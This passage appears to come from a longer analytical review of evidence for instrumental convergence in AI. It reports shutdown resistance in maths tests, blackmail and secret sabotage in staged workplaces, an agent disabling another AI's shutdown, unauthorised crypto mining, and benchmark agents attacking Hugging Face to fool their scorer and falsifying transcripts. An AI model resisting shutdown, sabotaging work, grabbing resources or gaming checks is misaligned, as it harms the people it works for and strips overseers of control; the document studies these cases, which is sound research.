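So neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence about the thesis. The fall does count against a simple version of it, in which any reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to seek power. But a model trained with a program that checks sums gets no reward for acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, so it has little reason to learn those habits. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing whatever produces it.

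*Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to what the second mark requires. The agents work in simulated computer systems with ordinary files, logs, tools and company policies, and the prompts do little to push them towards self-preservation or taking resources. Each model gets 168 runs, which is enough to detect common behaviour, but a model that misbehaved in one run in 200 on average would have a 43% chance of getting through all 168 without misbehaving.

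### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, first reported in 2025 that some models sabotage their own shutdown. Thorstad describes a later version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which tested thirteen models. Each model worked through maths problems that it had to request one at a time. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

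Schlatter and colleagues then told the models in advance to allow a shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when it was told to comply even if it couldn't finish its task, and 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that a stricter instruction raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The results may differ because Palisade put the instruction in the user's message in some runs and in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) in others.

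Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation. The model is instructed both to finish the maths and to let itself be shut down, and it isn't clear which instruction takes priority. The company's interpretability team built several versions of a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
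|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted a model as non-compliant if it first tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The clear instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no failures in 500 runs each, but even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own in the same environment.

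The last two rows of the table are the most informative. If Gemini valued its own existence, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more, and finishing the maths shouldn't have made it willing to stop. The team concludes that the experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive. But the thesis predicts that a system will resist shutdown only while it has work left, as Yudkowsky wrote of one-time goals in 2001, and this doesn't require a survival drive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) draws the same distinction, and attributes this kind of behaviour to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and some awareness of their situation.

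A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the models follow the logic of instrumental convergence but give more weight to explicit instructions. He expects this logic to have more influence as developers train models on longer tasks, and he doubts that anyone can write an instruction against every harmful means a clever system might think of. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model reasons that a shutdown would stop it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow kind and the habit of following instructions explained all the results. The commenter answered that he had only ever meant the narrow kind, because a model that reasons this way about one task can do so about the next.

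The commenter is right that the thesis needs only the narrow kind, as long as it recurs across tasks. The experiment has the third mark but lacks the first, because every model had the same task and the results therefore can't show that it recurs.

The second mark is doubtful as well. In 33% of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Failures were less frequent after a warning, but the figure for those was 89%. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may bypass it in an attempt to do what the user wants. A better experiment would give the model a goal through training instead of the prompt, so that no instruction to finish the task competed with the instruction to stop.

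Thorstad adds that this was only one task, that it involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The last point is true only of the runs in which models were told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three of the leading models resisted about nine times in ten. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, suggests adding pressure, through higher stakes or a shutdown that looks like a system fault, to see whether resistance returns when the instructions are still clear.

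### Blackmail in a staged office

In Anthropic's best-known experiment, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail him, according to the company's description, which Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, a note on his blog. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies and found that the problem wasn't unique to its own. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, the threat of replacement was sometimes enough by itself, and explicit safety warnings didn't eliminate the blackmail.

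The obvious objection is that the scenario was written to end this way. The inbox contains one threat, one secret and one person whom both concern. This setup is familiar from thrillers, so there is a serious possibility that the model was imitating them. Yet the model still had to connect the facts and see how they could help it, so the scenario does show that it could find a harmful means without anyone pointing to it. The scenario doesn't show whether the model would look for such means in an inbox of ten thousand dull emails.

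A second objection is that the results depend on how the prompts are worded. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. Companies almost never use such language in practice. This is reassuring about office assistants but less damaging to the thesis, which is about what a system will do if it has a goal. A prompt that stresses the goal may be what gives the model one. However, the model may also treat the emphasis as permission to use any means, and a test that varies only the emphasis can't distinguish between these explanations.

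Dawn Song's team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left such language out. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another AI system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together. This behaviour is harder to attribute to insistent instructions, but it isn't clearly instrumental either. Protecting another system helps a model with its own task only if that system will be useful later. The researchers could test whether the model was protecting a useful system or acting out loyalty by comparing how it treats helpful peers and friendly but useless ones.

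Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the original blackmail tests, say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on those scenarios. They looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the model works for an AI laboratory that is about to run an experiment that the model has objected to on AI welfare grounds. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and separated secret sabotage from open interference, in which the model blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team.

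Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and kept it secret in 11. Kimi K2.6 acted in secret once, and the other ten models never did. These eleven models interfered openly in 80 of their 220 runs. With only 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true rate of secret sabotage could plausibly be anywhere between 34% and 74%.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures. They kept rewriting the scenario until it produced failures, mostly using two of the models, one of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the possibility of a test affected its behaviour.

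Nobody asked for the sabotage, so it has the second mark. But it served Gemini's objection to the experiment rather than a task someone had given it, and it brought Gemini no lasting resources or influence, so it looks more like a protest than a bid for power. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail because the team would restart it, so it acted in secret. That secrecy is still relevant to the thesis, because hiding from people who could stop you is useful for a great many goals, including good ones.

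### Losing control of a simple task

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) examined whether language models ever behave like the machine in the paperclip story. They tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks that reward balance.

- Harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it.
- Keep one quantity near a target.
- Keep two quantities near their targets.
- Build up two totals evenly, when each extra unit is worth less than the last.

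Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model received its whole history and a separate score for each objective.

Both models mostly managed the single quantity. With two quantities, they often did well for dozens of steps and then let one grow out of control. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added by 5 units each step, with a few interruptions, and finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. In the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku started sensibly but from step 11 put everything into one total, which reached 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved the results but didn't prevent the failures.

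This behaviour looks like the paperclip maximiser's, but it lost the models far more points than it gained them. At step 99, GPT-4o mini gained 325 points for adding 325 units and lost 109,840 for being so far above the target. At its last step, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained about 1 point for its harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. A capable optimiser with these scores would have stopped at once. The behaviour has the second mark, since the models were instructed to do the opposite, but it clearly lacks the third.

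Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations, including that training has left the models with a habit of maximising when they are unsure, and that the models copy their own recent actions. The second explanation fits the runaway sequence of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 well, because 40 is the obvious next number. One could test it by hiding the history, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the tasks don't really require. If the runaway disappeared, we'd know that the model was continuing a pattern and not pursuing a quantity.

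The study presents its results as evidence about behaviour, not its causes, and it gives selected examples instead of reporting how often each failure occurred. Both models are also well behind current ones. The study does establish that a system can act in extreme ways without having an extreme goal. A model controlling a real pump or budget could cause damage this way, and arguments about power-seeking wouldn't help predict it.

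### Agents that went beyond their task

Nobody set up the next cases to provoke the behaviour, so the objection that the scenarios were scripted does not apply, but the cases also lack experimental controls. ROME is a programming agent developed by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own paper, describes how they trained it by reinforcement learning in large numbers of closed-off computing environments. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that, during training, security alarms alerted the developers that the agent was trying to mine cryptocurrency, using processors meant for its own training.

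The developers ruled out a planted instruction or other manipulation as the cause of the agent's cryptocurrency mining, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes them as saying that the prompts hadn't requested the mining and the tasks didn't require it. TodayOnChain's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that they called it an instrumental side effect of letting the agent use tools by itself.

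ROME's attempt to turn the computers it took into money looks like resource acquisition, but it may not have been instrumental. Money helps a programming agent only if it can spend the money on something that helps with the programming, and these accounts describe no such plan. The agent was also diverting computing power away from its own training. It might have come to value resources for their own sake, like the agent that hoarded keys. Or it might have repeated something common in its training text, since criminals who break into servers very often use them to mine cryptocurrency. ROME has the second mark, but whether it has the third and fourth is unresolved.

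Lynch and colleagues mention a smaller case in which the purpose is easier to see. An autonomous agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was a means of overcoming his opposition. But some people also do this online when a project rejects their work, so imitation could explain it just as well.

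The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can break into software provided for the purpose. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their assigned targets.

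METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces the attack to benchmark tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to get a passing mark. They soon worked out the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scoring system, not to steal the answers.

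This fits the earlier calculation in which agents with very few options had good reason to gamble. An agent with an impossible task has no honest way to succeed, so almost anything that might help is worth trying. The behaviour also qualifies the hope that a modest goal needs only modest means. The goal was only to pass one test, yet hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for clues about how to pass it.

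The case has more of the four marks than any of the others. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR quotes reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack served the goal as they understood it. Imitation explains this case less well than it explains the blackmail, because the agents ran experiments, shared the results and changed their plans accordingly, and they could not have learned from any story how this scoring system worked. But OpenAI had asked them to break into software, so they were already hacking when they went beyond their task.

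Whether this was convergence or the pursuit of one task depends on how we describe the goal. The agents had many different targets, yet they all sought information, allies, access to more systems, and control over what the people in charge would see, as the thesis predicts. But they were also all trying to get a passing mark from the same scoring system, so it is hardly surprising that they sought the same means. Agents with unrelated tasks, such as booking flights and designing a bridge, wouldn't have had that goal in common. The incident shows instrumental convergence on a large scale, but only within one kind of goal.

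Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, to produce information for the group. This doesn't fit a simple picture of goal pursuit, because an agent that cared only about its own mark would have left the experiments to the others. Perhaps these agents had already given up on their own marks, or their goal was closer to beating the scoring system than to passing. They may also have picked up the habits of the human teams and online forums in their training text.

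METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% joined, though we don't know how many of the rest had the chance.

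Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If METR is right about the motive, developers could also try removing the pressure by checking that tasks are possible and giving agents credit for reporting that they are stuck.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count doesn't give a rate, because we don't know how many agents ran without incident. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. The experts could then give the same agents tasks that are possible, or tasks that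 nobody scores, and see whether the agents still seek allies and access.
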